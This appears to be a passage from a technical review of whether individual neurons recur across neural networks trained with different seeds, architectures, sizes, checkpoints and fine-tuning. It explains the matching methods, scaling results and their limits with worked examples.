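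| Position | Distance from the start of the text | Various rising and falling patterns | First three layers |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts | Medical text, places in Japan, non-English text | No typical depth reported |

Unigram units are the most common. They are a little surprising, because the model already starts with a separate vector for every token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these vectors don't hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the units extend them. Some of the units distinguish "an" as a word from the same letters at the start of "anagram" or in the middle of "gigantism".

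The tests are better at finding some families than others, because it's easier to write a program that checks whether a token is a comma than one that checks whether a text is about Canada. For semantic units, Gurnee and colleagues relied on the source of each text and on topics they had labelled by hand. They expect this left many interpretable units unclassified, so the list probably underrepresents units with more abstract roles.

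### Depth and agreement between seeds

Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer of the other network for each unit's best match and found that the best matches cluster at similar depths. If depth made no difference, only about 4% of the units in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, would have their best match in the same layer. The clustering suggests that features develop in a similar order in each network. It also means that a search could save computation by comparing each layer only with its counterpart and that layer's immediate neighbours, which would take 70 pairs of layers instead of 576.

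The choice of comparison network matters little. Gurnee and colleagues found each unit's best correlation in each of the four other networks, then subtracted the lowest of these four values from the highest. The difference averages 0.049 for all units and 0.105 for universal ones. A universal unit whose highest value is 0.80 would therefore typically have a lowest value of about 0.70. The average over all units is less informative than it looks, because a unit with no good match anywhere will have similarly low values in all four networks.

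The small differences are relevant to how Li and colleagues interpreted their worst-matched units. If a feature were "not always learned", its unit would have a close counterpart in some networks and none in others, and the difference would be large. This seems uncommon in GPT-2, where a unit that lacks a counterpart in one network usually lacks one in the others too. That pattern fits better with the idea that the unit mixes features in a way specific to its own network. The evidence is indirect, because an average can hide a minority of units with large differences, and image classifiers may behave differently. Li and colleagues trained four networks, so the same calculation on their data would test their interpretation directly.

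### Near-duplicates

Many universal units seem to have near-duplicates in their own network. Gurnee and colleagues found several units for the same word, and 105 for the beginning of a text. Under semi-matching, all the duplicates can share one partner and each counts as universal, so the number of distinct features with a counterpart is smaller than 1,253. If the 105 units all belong to GPT-2 medium, they make up about one in twelve of its universal units.

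Duplicates look wasteful, since a single unit with larger outgoing weights could do the same work. Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations:

- Weight decay can make two small units cheaper than one large one.
- Dropout might reward having a spare copy.
- Some copies may be leftovers from earlier in training that no longer do anything useful.
- The copies may share a common feature but differ in rarer ones.
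- Each copy may compute the same feature with its own errors, so that their combined signal is more accurate.

Whether weight decay favours duplicates depends on the weights. Suppose a unit's outgoing weights have length 3 and its incoming weights have length 1. The penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. Splitting the unit into two copies, each with the outgoing weights halved, lowers the penalty to 2 × (2.25 + 1) = 6.5. If both lengths are 3, splitting raises the penalty from 18 to 22.5, because the second copy adds its own incoming weights.

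Dropout is a less convincing explanation for the redundancy. These models apply it to the output of the whole MLP layer, not to single MLP units, so a spare copy of a unit gives no direct protection against it. Dropout also can't explain why GPT-2 small has more redundant weights than GPT-2 medium, since both use the same dropout rate.

Gurnee and colleagues favour the last two explanations because very few pairs have nearly identical weights. A network could easily contain both kinds of duplicate. The inputs on which two copies disagree should include recognisable topics or words if the copies respond to different rare features, and should look like noise if the copies make independent errors.

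### Comparing the percentages

In the networks of Li and colleagues, about 35% of all convolutional units have a match above 0.5. In the language models of Gurnee and colleagues, between 1% and 4% of units pass a threshold of 0.5. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that units recur far more often in image classifiers.

Li and colleagues applied the threshold to the raw correlation with one other network, while Gurnee and colleagues first subtracted a baseline and averaged over four networks. A unit with a raw correlation of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 would count as matched in the first study but not in the second. The second study also searched more candidates, at least 36,864 for each GPT-2 unit, compared with 96 to 384 in the same layer for each convolutional unit. The larger search raises the best correlation, but it also raises the baseline. The subtraction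 probably has a bigger effect than the search size, which would make the second study stricter, but measuring how much stricter would require computing the same score for both.

The studies also compare different kinds of units. A convolutional channel applies one small filter across a whole picture, and first-layer filters can only detect simple local patterns such as edges and patches of colour. An MLP unit in a language model can respond to anything from a single letter to the topic of a passage. Even if the studies scored matches identically, their results could differ because of the task, the architecture or the number of features relative to the number of units.

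### Replications

Nandan and colleagues come closest to a replication. They compared five GPT-2 small models and found that 5.7% of units were universal at their last checkpoint, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16%. Part of the gap probably comes from applying the threshold to each comparison network separately and then averaging the percentages. Suppose a unit has excess correlations of 0.6, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. It counts as universal in one of the four comparisons, but its average of 0.49 is below the threshold. A unit whose average is above the threshold can also fail in some comparisons, but units just below the threshold are more common than units just above it, so applying the threshold separately should give a higher share. Nandan and colleagues also used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and checkpoints from three quarters of the way through training.

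The result supports the finding that GPT-2 small has a high share of universal units, but it adds little evidence about other training runs. The models come from the same public collection that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the two studies probably examined the same networks.

Evidence from newer language models is still missing. The largest models in which either study matched units across seeds have 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and training several large models that differ only in their seed is expensive. Dravid and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in 2026, still cite the GPT-2 experiment as the study of units shared across seeds in language models. Their own comparisons include models with up to 30 billion parameters, but they pair models from different families, which also differ in architecture and training data.

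## What matches across architectures and model sizes

Networks from different families may differ in architecture, training data, training task and size, and each could reduce the number of matching units. In 2020, Wu and colleagues made an early comparison across five families of language models. ELMo processes text in both directions with LSTMs, though one variant uses a transformer. GPT and GPT-2 predict the next token, BERT fills in hidden words, and XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order. Wu and colleagues ran all the models on the same text, the development set of the Penn Treebank.

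### Similar layers, different coordinates

The unit-level score, neuronsim, was high between layers of the same model and low between models. Measures that compare whole layers gave a different result. One of them, centred kernel alignment, measures how far words with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in another, and rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the score. By this measure, many layers of different models were fairly similar. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons.

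That conclusion doesn't carry over to MLP units, because the transformer "neurons" it describes are residual-stream coordinates. De Varda and colleagues found that these coordinates match across models hardly better than randomly rotated axes. Scores within a model are high because each layer adds its output to the stream, so coordinate 12 after layer 5 is roughly coordinate 12 after layer 4 plus an update. The two will often correlate strongly, whatever they represent.

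Wu and colleagues also predicted each coordinate from a weighted sum of all the coordinates in another layer, and this gave the highest similarities between models. A weighted sum can't fit worse than the best single coordinate, since all the weight could go on that coordinate. Still, the result fits the idea that the models hold similar information along different axes.

Models from the same family resembled each other more than models from different families. But models in a family share training data as well as architecture, and Wu and colleagues point out that they couldn't separate the two influences without expensive retraining. They also compared randomly initialised GPT-2 and XLNet models using centred kernel alignment, and even these were more similar within a family. Architecture alone therefore explains some of the resemblance between whole layers, but this comparison did not cover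 single units.

### Image generators and classifiers

*Rosetta Neurons* looked for matches between networks that generate images and networks that take images as input. The three generators were BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. Of the other five networks, one was trained with class labels, one with captions, and three without labels. Most of the eight were trained on ImageNet, so shared data may explain some of the matches.

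The method first pairs a generator's units with those of each network that takes images as input, keeping a pair if each unit is among the other's five best matches. It then keeps only the generator units that have a partner in every one of those networks, and groups near-duplicates by matching the generator with itself. This typically left around 50 groups, which *Rosetta Neurons* calls concepts, for a given dataset and set of models. They include object parts such as heads and hands, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. This number counts groups, so it does not give the share of all units that match.

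As one of three checks on its matches, *Rosetta Neurons* displayed the activations of matched units as heat maps, which usually highlighted the same part of the picture. But in one example, units that seemed to detect a dog's tongue were active where the tongue would normally be, even though it wasn't visible. Both networks may have learned where tongues usually appear, in which case the match is real but the label "tongue" is wrong.

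For the second check, the method records the activation maps that a photo produces in the matched units of a vision network, then searches for a generator input that produces similar maps in the generator units matched to them. Photos of dogs produced pictures of cats in the same pose. Adding the matched units to an existing reconstruction method also made its copies of 5,000 ImageNet photos more accurate, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. But the baseline had no extra guidance. Guidance from randomly paired units would have been a better control, because any additional information about a photo's layout might help.

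For the third check, *Rosetta Neurons* edited images by lowering the activation maps of one or two hand-picked units and searching for a generator input that fit the new maps. This removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate. These edits make the labels more convincing, but the examples were picked by hand, and the paper reports no chance baseline for the matches themselves.

The method failed on diffusion models, which usually build a picture in many small steps. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the noisy picture entering each step may influence the result more than any single unit does. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues returned to the problem with diffusion models that need only one step, and found many matches. This fits the earlier explanation, but the one-step models differ in other ways too.

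### How the number of matches grows

Dravid and colleagues measured how the number of matches changes as models grow. They compared MLP units in four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They also compared diffusion models with three families of vision models (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio), with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each language comparison used about 10 million tokens from the Pile, and each vision comparison used about 50,000 generated images. In both cases, they counted mutual nearest neighbours between models of similar size.

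The language models don't all split text into the same tokens, so Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both tokenisers have a boundary and averaged each unit's activations within each piece. In the earlier example of "unhappiness", the shared pieces are "unhappi" and "ness". A unit that fires only on "un" still contributes at half strength, whereas keeping only the last token of the word would miss it.

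The number of matches *R* followed a power law in the average number of units *x*:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches (10^0.6 ≈ 4). For example, if 4,000 of 40,000 units match in a small model, about 16,000 of 400,000 match in the larger one, so the matched share drops from 10% to 4%.

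The language models have from about 40 thousand to 2 million units, a fifty-fold range. Over that range, the uncertainty about the exponent matters:

| Exponent | Matches multiply by | Matched share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14% of its former value |
| 0.6 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 31% |

The baselines with untrained networks and shuffled inputs showed no such growth. Pairing units that are among each other's *k* best matches, instead of only mutual nearest neighbours, raised the number of pairs but left the exponent in a similar range, so the growth doesn't depend on requiring mutual nearest neighbours.

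The exact form of the law is less certain. The fits have an R² of about 0.99, but four of the ten curves have only three points each, and almost any steady increase over three points looks like a power law. Other things besides model size also change along a curve. In the vision experiments, for example, the smaller and larger diffusion models come from different families.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception and showed no steady increase. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training method encourages intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. Gurnee and colleagues also found slightly fewer universal units in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, although an exponent of 0.6 would predict 80% more. They compared models trained from different seeds rather than models from different families, and they required a minimum excess correlation.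 Both results can therefore be right, but the growth may depend on how strong a match has to be.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth by assuming that features compete for a limited amount of clean representation. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much a clean signal for the feature would reduce the network's errors. Importance falls as a power of rank:

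$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

There are always more features than units, so some features have to share units. The isolation score *s*<sub>r</sub> is the variance ratio from the correlation formula. It is the variance from feature *r* divided by the variance from everything else, measured in the unit most dedicated to *r*.

The model assumes that the network chooses the scores to maximise its total benefit within a budget that grows with the number of units *N*:

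$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\;\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 times the feature's importance, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10 times that importance. The budget reflects a limit on total variance of the activations, and κ is a constant.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some of the budget from one feature to another would help. The extra benefit is *w*<sub>r</sub>/(1 + *s*<sub>r</sub>), and setting it equal for all these features gives

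$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

Features beyond the cutoff rank *r*₀ get no isolation and stay mixed. Adding up the isolation scores shows that the required budget grows roughly as *r*₀ to the power β, so the cutoff grows as *N* to the power 1/β. The number of features above any fixed isolation score grows at the same rate. If these features produce the matches, the power law's exponent is 1/β, which is below 1.

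With β = 2, for example, quadrupling the number of units doubles the cutoff. The table shows the effect of raising the cutoff from 100 to 200. Its correlations are between dedicated units in two networks of the same size, assuming the rest of their activity is unrelated.

| Feature's rank | Score, smaller networks | Correlation | Score, larger networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
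| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the number of units quadruples, the number of features with a correlation above 0.5 only doubles, from about 71 to 141, so the matched share halves. Features that already had a dedicated unit, such as the one at rank 50, become cleaner. The number of features without a dedicated unit grows faster than the cutoff rises, so the remaining units become more mixed on average. Dravid and colleagues call this growing gap the Neuron Polarization Effect.

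The model gives a plausible reason why growth is sublinear in the number of units, but the measured exponents don't test it, because nobody measured β separately and any exponent below 1 fits some value of β. An exponent of 0.6, for instance, requires β ≈ 1.67. Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations in which the matching procedure recovered the predicted growth. But they built the model's isolation scores into the simulated activations, so the simulations support the link between isolation and matching, not the claim that trained networks allocate capacity this way.

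Some details of the theory look unrealistic too. With β = 2, the most important feature takes about 60% of the budget in a network of any size. The budget comes from the total variance, so one unit would need more than half the variance of all the units combined. The theory also requires matched units to have an isolation score above 1, which means a correlation above 0.5, while the experiments counted mutual nearest neighbours at any correlation.

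### Matched units become more selective

The second prediction, that matched units become cleaner as models grow, is easier to test. In language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each unit's outgoing weights with the output vector of every token. A unit that strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest has a high kurtosis on this measure. The average kurtosis of matched units rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5, while that of unmatched units stayed near the value for a normal distribution.

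This is useful evidence because the matching used only activations, not outgoing weights. But a few extreme units can raise an average kurtosis considerably, so the result doesn't show that most matched units became more selective. The measure also misses units that mainly affect later layers rather than the output.

For vision models, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most activated each unit, with heat maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of units with a single feature rose with model size among matched units and fell among unmatched units.

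As a check on these judgements, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a unit. It was right for 79% of the pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. This is reassuring, but the task was fairly easy because five pictures ranked just below the 20 that activated the unit most, and the other five came from the half that activated it least. A second feature that activates the unit more weakly might not appear in either group.

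In larger Pythia models, more of the matched units' strongest activations also came from computer code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the text. Unmatched units did not show this shift. All Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. In the capacity model, specialised features rank lower and get their own units only once the network is large enough.

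### Filtering code with a single unit

Dravid and colleagues then tested whether one matched unit could pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They used the Pile to choose a matched unit in Pythia-6.9B whose highest activations were on JavaScript, and ranked the functions by the unit's average activation. They took the top functions until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the collection's JavaScript training set. For comparison, they did the same with an unmatched unit from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript.

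They then continued training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. F1 combines the share of selected code that is JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript that the filter finds.

| Training data | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 6.73 |
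| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched unit's selection | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched unit's selection | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

In this collection, the matched unit found nearly all the JavaScript, and training on the data it selected worked about as well as training on the correctly labelled data. The unmatched unit did little better than random at finding JavaScript, because it also fired on PHP and other web code.

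However, the experiment compares only one matched unit with one unmatched unit, so it can't show that matched units are generally better detectors. It also shows that top examples can be misleading. Judging by their top examples, both units seemed to detect JavaScript, and only a test on many other functions revealed that the unmatched unit failed as a detector.

### Interpretability scores and maximum correlation

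Zhou and Klindt looked for the same connection across all units, without first dividing them into matched and unmatched. They rated each unit with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, an automated measure of how well example inputs predict which other inputs will activate the unit. They compared this rating with the unit's highest absolute correlation with any unit in another model.

The experiment used four image networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers) and 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Matching each network to the other three gives twelve comparisons, and in all twelve, units with higher ratings tended to have higher maximum correlations. The twelve results aren't independent, since each network appears in six of them, but their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance. For the transformers, the units were coordinates of the vector that summarises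 the whole picture, so they don't have the privileged axes of MLP units.

The relationship was weaker in the small language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Zhou and Klindt gave them 100,000 common words one at a time and recorded only the last layer. Isolated words can't reveal whether a unit responds to grammar or the topic of a passage. The ratings also depended on word similarities computed from GPT-2 small's word vectors, so the ratings of GPT-2's units were not fully independent of the model.

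Zhou and Klindt also used recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques that saw the same 3,200 pictures. When they matched the 110 neurons to the other animal's 58, the correlation between a neuron's rating and the strength of its best match was 0.158 (p = 0.0986). Matching the 58 to the 110 gave 0.135 (p = 0.312). Neither correlation is statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the relationship holds in brains. Zhou and Klindt suggest that the second result is weaker because the numbers of candidates were unequal. A simpler explanation is that the two correlations are nearly equal, and 58 neurons provide less evidence than 110.

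### From recurring to interpretable

There is fair evidence that recurring units are more interpretable on average. Matched units scored higher on measures based on weights, pictures and predictions, and theory gives a reason to expect mixtures of features to differ between networks. Recurrence is a much less reliable sign that any single unit is interpretable, because the same properties can produce both a good match and a good interpretability score.

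One such property is having a dominant feature. The two "bank" units from the earlier example correlate at 0.99 despite their different rare features. If "bank" also produces their strongest activations, all 20 top examples will show it. Both tests would then miss the same rare features, and each unit would wrongly appear to have a single meaning.

Interpretability scores and maximum correlations could also rise together partly because both tend to be higher for units that fire rarely and strongly. The inputs that activate such a unit most stand out clearly from the rest, which makes a pattern easier to recognise. The unit's correlation with a similar unit also depends mostly on those few inputs, so small differences elsewhere hardly matter.

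A feature that occurs once per million tokens appears only about ten times in a sample of 10 million. With so few examples, a unit that represents the feature may go unmatched or be matched to the wrong unit by chance, even if its meaning is clear. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a unit is hard to interpret.

Selection could also explain part of the trend with size. Suppose units have normally distributed interpretability scores that don't change as models grow, and the best-scoring units are the ones that match. If the matched share falls from 10% to 4%, the average score of matched units rises from 1.75 to 2.15 standard deviations above the mean, because only the higher-scoring units still match. But the unmatched average would also rise slightly, from −0.20 to −0.09. Dravid and colleagues found that unmatched units became less selective, so a smaller matched share can't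 be the whole explanation.

The overall comparisons did not match the two groups by layer or by how often the units fire. Comparing units that are alike in both respects, and judging them on weak as well as strong activations, would show whether recurrence across models adds anything beyond sparsity. The answer matters in practice because matching two models of about 30 billion parameters took roughly 24 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, whereas finding the sparsest units in one model requires no second model or table of correlations.

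## Whether units keep their function across layers, training and fine-tuning

When two networks come from the same starting weights, their units are already numbered the same way. Fine-tuning, which trains a network further on new and usually narrower data, changes unit 17's weights but not its position. The same is true between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Researchers can therefore check whether unit 17 still responds to the same inputs without first searching for its match.

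### Same-index and maximum correlation

Run the earlier and the later network on the same text, split into the same tokens. Each unit then gets two scores:

$$s_i=\rho(X_i,X'_i),\qquad m_i=\max_j\,\rho(X_i,X'_j)$$

Here *X* is a unit's activations in the earlier network and *X′* its activations in the later one. The same-index correlation *s* compares the unit with its own later self. The maximum-correlation score *m* compares it with every unit of the later network, itself included, so *m* is never lower than *s*. The numbers in this table are invented:

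| Unit | Same-index correlation | Maximum correlation | Best match in the later network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 17 | The response stayed in place |
| 42 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 310 | The response moved, or a twin carries it |
| 58 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 77 | No single unit carries it |
| 63 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 205 | The unit drifted, and another is now closer to its old response |

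Unit 42 needs a closer look, because its scores fit two different histories. Either unit 310 took over the response during training, or it was a near-duplicate of unit 42 all along and only unit 42 changed. The correlation between the two units in the earlier network separates these cases, and unit 310's own same-index correlation already narrows it down. If that is 0.95, unit 310 has barely changed, and its earlier correlation with unit 42 must have been at least

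$$0.88\times0.95-\sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.95^2)}\approx0.69$$

In that case, the twin was present before fine-tuning began. If unit 310's same-index correlation is only 0.10, the same reasoning shows that the earlier correlation was at most 0.56, so unit 310 must have acquired much of the response later.

The network may no longer compute the response that unit 58 lost, or the response may now be spread across several units. For example, suppose unit 58 used to fire at a fixed strength on ten equally common words that together make up 2% of the text, and ten later units now fire on one word each. Each later unit has a correlation of only 0.31 with the old unit 58, although their sum reproduces it exactly. With thirty words and thirty units, the correlation drops to 0.18.

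Chance is a smaller problem for *s* than for *m*, because *s* involves no search. With 10,000 independent inputs, sampling noise in *s* is about 0.01, while the highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates is about 0.05. Nuisance signals are a bigger concern, because a fine-tuned copy inherits them from the original. For example, a unit with a very large activation on the first token of every text will probably keep it after fine-tuning, and that alone can keep *s* high even if the unit's responses to other tokens change.

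The same-index correlation also depends on the choice of text. After fine-tuning on contracts, a unit might respond to news articles exactly as before but to contracts quite differently. A sample with few contracts would give a correlation close to 1, so *s* is worth computing separately on the new kind of text and on the old.

In a long series of checkpoints, high correlations between neighbours don't guarantee a high correlation between the first and last. If each step has a correlation of 0.95 and the changes are unrelated to one another, the correlation after ten steps is about 0.60. If every change is in the same direction, it falls to about zero after five steps. Researchers should therefore compare each checkpoint with the first one as well as with its neighbour.

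### Why unchanged weights don't guarantee an unchanged response

Comparing a unit's weights before and after fine-tuning is not enough to tell whether its function has changed, because the weights only determine how the unit responds to the signals it receives from earlier layers. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2*x* − 1), where *x* comes from the previous layer. If that layer produces *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four inputs, the unit's activations are 0, 1, 3 and 5. If fine-tuning changes only the previous layer, so that it produces 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the same inputs, the unit's activations become 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its same-index correlation is then −0.97, even though its weights have not changed.

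A unit's weights can also change a lot without changing its response, as when the earlier layer doubles its output and the unit halves its incoming weights. Unchanged weights guarantee an unchanged response only when everything before the unit is fixed too. If fine-tuning freezes the first six layers of a transformer and the vectors that represent its tokens, every unit in those layers has a same-index correlation of exactly 1, apart from units that never vary.

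A unit can also keep its response but lose its function. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues (not the Wu of the neuronsim paper) studied "entropy neurons", which help regulate how confident a language model is in its predictions. These units have unusually large weights, but they write mostly in directions that have no direct effect on the scores for the next token. They regulate confidence by changing the length of the residual-stream vector, which alters how much the final normalisation step scales those scores down. If fine-tuning changed the last weight matrix so that these directions affected the scores directly, the same activations would raise and lower the scores of particular tokens, even though the same-index correlation could stay at 1.

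### Copying between the layers of one model

The layers of a single model also come from one training run, but whether the same index refers to corresponding units from one layer to the next depends on the kind of unit. Indices do correspond in the residual stream, because a skip connection carries each coordinate's old value forward unchanged to the same position, and the layer adds its update to that value.

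A small calculation gives an idea of how much correlation this produces. Let a coordinate have a variance of 1, and let every layer add an update with a variance of *v* that is unrelated to anything before it. The correlation between the coordinate and its value *k* layers later is then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+kv}}$$

With *v* = 0.25, the correlation is 0.89 after one layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve. Neighbouring layers look very similar and the similarity falls gradually with distance, even though no layer in this example repeats another layer's computation.

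The unit-level scores of Wu and colleagues fit this pattern, since neighbouring layers were the most similar. Scores were high within each model and low between models, which they interpret as showing that different layers of a model have similar individual neurons. This describes the scores accurately, but in the transformers' residual streams, copying alone would produce both the high scores within a model and the extra similarity of neighbouring layers.

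Wu and colleagues' comparison with untrained models makes copying more plausible. Layers within a randomly initialised GPT-2 or XLNet were also highly similar to one another by centred kernel alignment, which compares whole layers, even though an untrained model has learned no computation that its layers could repeat. The bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of untrained ones, and Wu and colleagues suggested that untrained models may pass information upwards without processing it much. This evidence concerns whole layers rather than single coordinates, but the same skip connections carry both.

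Two easy checks help show whether a match between layers comes from copying. One is to look up the index of each best match, because copying pairs coordinate 12 with coordinate 12. The other is to correlate the layers' updates instead of the running totals. If what layer 4 adds to coordinate 12 correlates strongly with what layer 5 adds to it, the two layers are writing similar content.

MLP units don't have this problem in the same form. Each layer computes its units from the stream with its own incoming weights, and no connection copies unit 12 of layer 5 into position 12 of layer 6. A strong correlation between two MLP units in different layers therefore means that both layers compute a similar response. Copying can still contribute indirectly, because the stream carries information from one layer to the next. For example, units in layers 2 and 6 may both detect from the stream that the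 current token is a comma, or the unit in layer 6 may be responding to what the unit in layer 2 wrote. Correlation doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

In image networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-50, channels recorded after the addition contain copies of earlier channels, unlike those recorded inside a block before the addition.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) followed features across layers using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In their language models, some features from early layers disappeared and then re-emerged in later ones, which they call semantic reactivation. If the layers simply copied features forward, we would expect those features to stay visible in between. However, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped representing the information,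 which could have remained in the residual stream in a form that the middle layers' autoencoders didn't pick out.

### Universal units during training

Nandan and colleagues looked for universal MLP units across five GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds, and repeated the search at several training checkpoints. They then measured the universal units' persistence, meaning how stable they are from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ablated universal units to see how the models' predictions changed.

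The study found high stability, particularly in early and deeper layers. Ablating universal units significantly affected predictions, as measured by cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

The paper exists in two versions, and they differ on points that affect how to read it:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
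| Checkpoints | Three, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps | Five |
| Where universal units are most stable | Deeper layers | Early and deeper layers |
| Measures of the effect of ablation | Loss and KL divergence | Cross-entropy loss |

The change in the second row matters most. In the first version, stability seems to increase with depth, but in the revised version it seems to dip in the middle layers. Anyone citing the paper for a trend with depth would need to check which version the claim comes from.

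KL divergence, which the first version also used, measures how much the model's whole set of next-token probabilities changes. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first token is the right one, and an ablation changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is therefore the more sensitive measure of whether a unit does something, while the loss shows whether what it does helps.

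Persistence, the share of universal units that remain universal at a later checkpoint, can be compared with the share expected by chance. Suppose 2,100 of the 36,864 units in GPT-2 small (about 5.7%) are universal at one checkpoint, and 1,680 of those, or 80%, are still universal at the next. If membership were random at each checkpoint, only about 120 (5.7%) would remain, so 80% would be strong evidence that universality is a lasting property of particular units.

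Remaining universal is not the same as keeping the same response. A unit whose excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as universal, even if its own activations have barely changed. Another might pass the threshold at both checkpoints but match different counterparts, because it responded to one thing at the first checkpoint and to something else at the second. The same-index correlation separates these cases and also allows a comparison with the other 94% of units. This comparison matters because learning rates usually fall during training, so all units tend to change less between later checkpoints. High stability among universal units is only remarkable if other units in the same layers are less stable.

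The timing of the checkpoints limits what they can show about how universal units emerge. In the first version, the earliest checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, and simple units, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, could have formed long before that. Sawmya and colleagues also looked at checkpoints and found that the features they studied appeared at fairly clear points in training and above certain model sizes. Testing whether universal units appear just as abruptly would require checkpoints spaced closely around the time they form.

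The ablation results show that universal units contribute to the predictions, but a large effect could be due to the units' large weights rather than their universality. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal units tend to have large weights, and removing a unit with large weights usually disturbs the output more than removing one with small weights, whether or not it has counterparts in other networks. The right controls are non-universal units from the same layer with similar weights and activations.

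Research on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information between tokens, also provides evidence against treating stability as a sign of importance. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared heads across independently trained language models and found that those in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. This resembles the dip in the revised results of Nandan and colleagues, though they compared checkpoints of one training run rather than separate runs. In the deeper layers, unstable heads became more important to the model's function than other heads in the same layer. If MLP units behave similarly, a study that ablates only stable, universal units could miss some of the units a model depends on most.

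### Fine-tuning BERT and XLNet

In 2020, Wu and colleagues published an early study of how fine-tuning affects similarity scores. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. In one task, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In the other three, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, or whether two questions mean the same thing. They then used several measures to compare the layers of the original and fine-tuned models.

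| Measure | What it compares | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | Whole layers | Top layers changed most, bottom layers least |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Each attention head with its closest counterpart | Same pattern; bottom layers stayed similar even across tasks |
| Localisation score | Similarity of single coordinates minus similarity of whole layers | Fell in the top layers |

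The effect of fine-tuning, measured by centred kernel alignment, varied with the task. In BERT, the sentiment task changed the top layers more than the other tasks did, perhaps because it is the only one with a single sentence as input. In XLNet, each task produced top layers unlike any layer of the models tuned on the other tasks.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it suits attention heads because a head's weights for one word are a distribution over the words it draws on. Since the score uses each head's closest counterpart, several heads can share a partner, as in semi-matching. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in the fine-tuned models, where many higher layers had a head very similar to one in the first layer, so a high score for such a head would not mean it had stayed the same.

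Wu and colleagues used a localisation score to measure how much the similarity between layers depends on single units. They averaged a layer's neuronsim with all the other layers, then subtracted the corresponding average for a measure based on the most strongly correlated directions in two layers, which can each combine several units. In the original models, the score mostly rose with depth. After fine-tuning, it fell in the top layers, and they suggest that these layers had learned high-level tasks that each need several units.

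The score may fall because responses become more distributed across units, but a difference between two averages can fall for many other reasons. If a top layer's unit-level average drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and its layer-level average from 0.25 to 0.22, the score falls from 0.15 to 0.08, but this is not evidence that any particular task now needs several units. The unit-level average also includes comparisons with other layers of the same model, which are similar because skip connections copy activations between them. Larger updates in the top layers would therefore lower the score without making any response more distributed. Correlating each coordinate with the same coordinate before fine-tuning would have tested more directly whether it kept its function.

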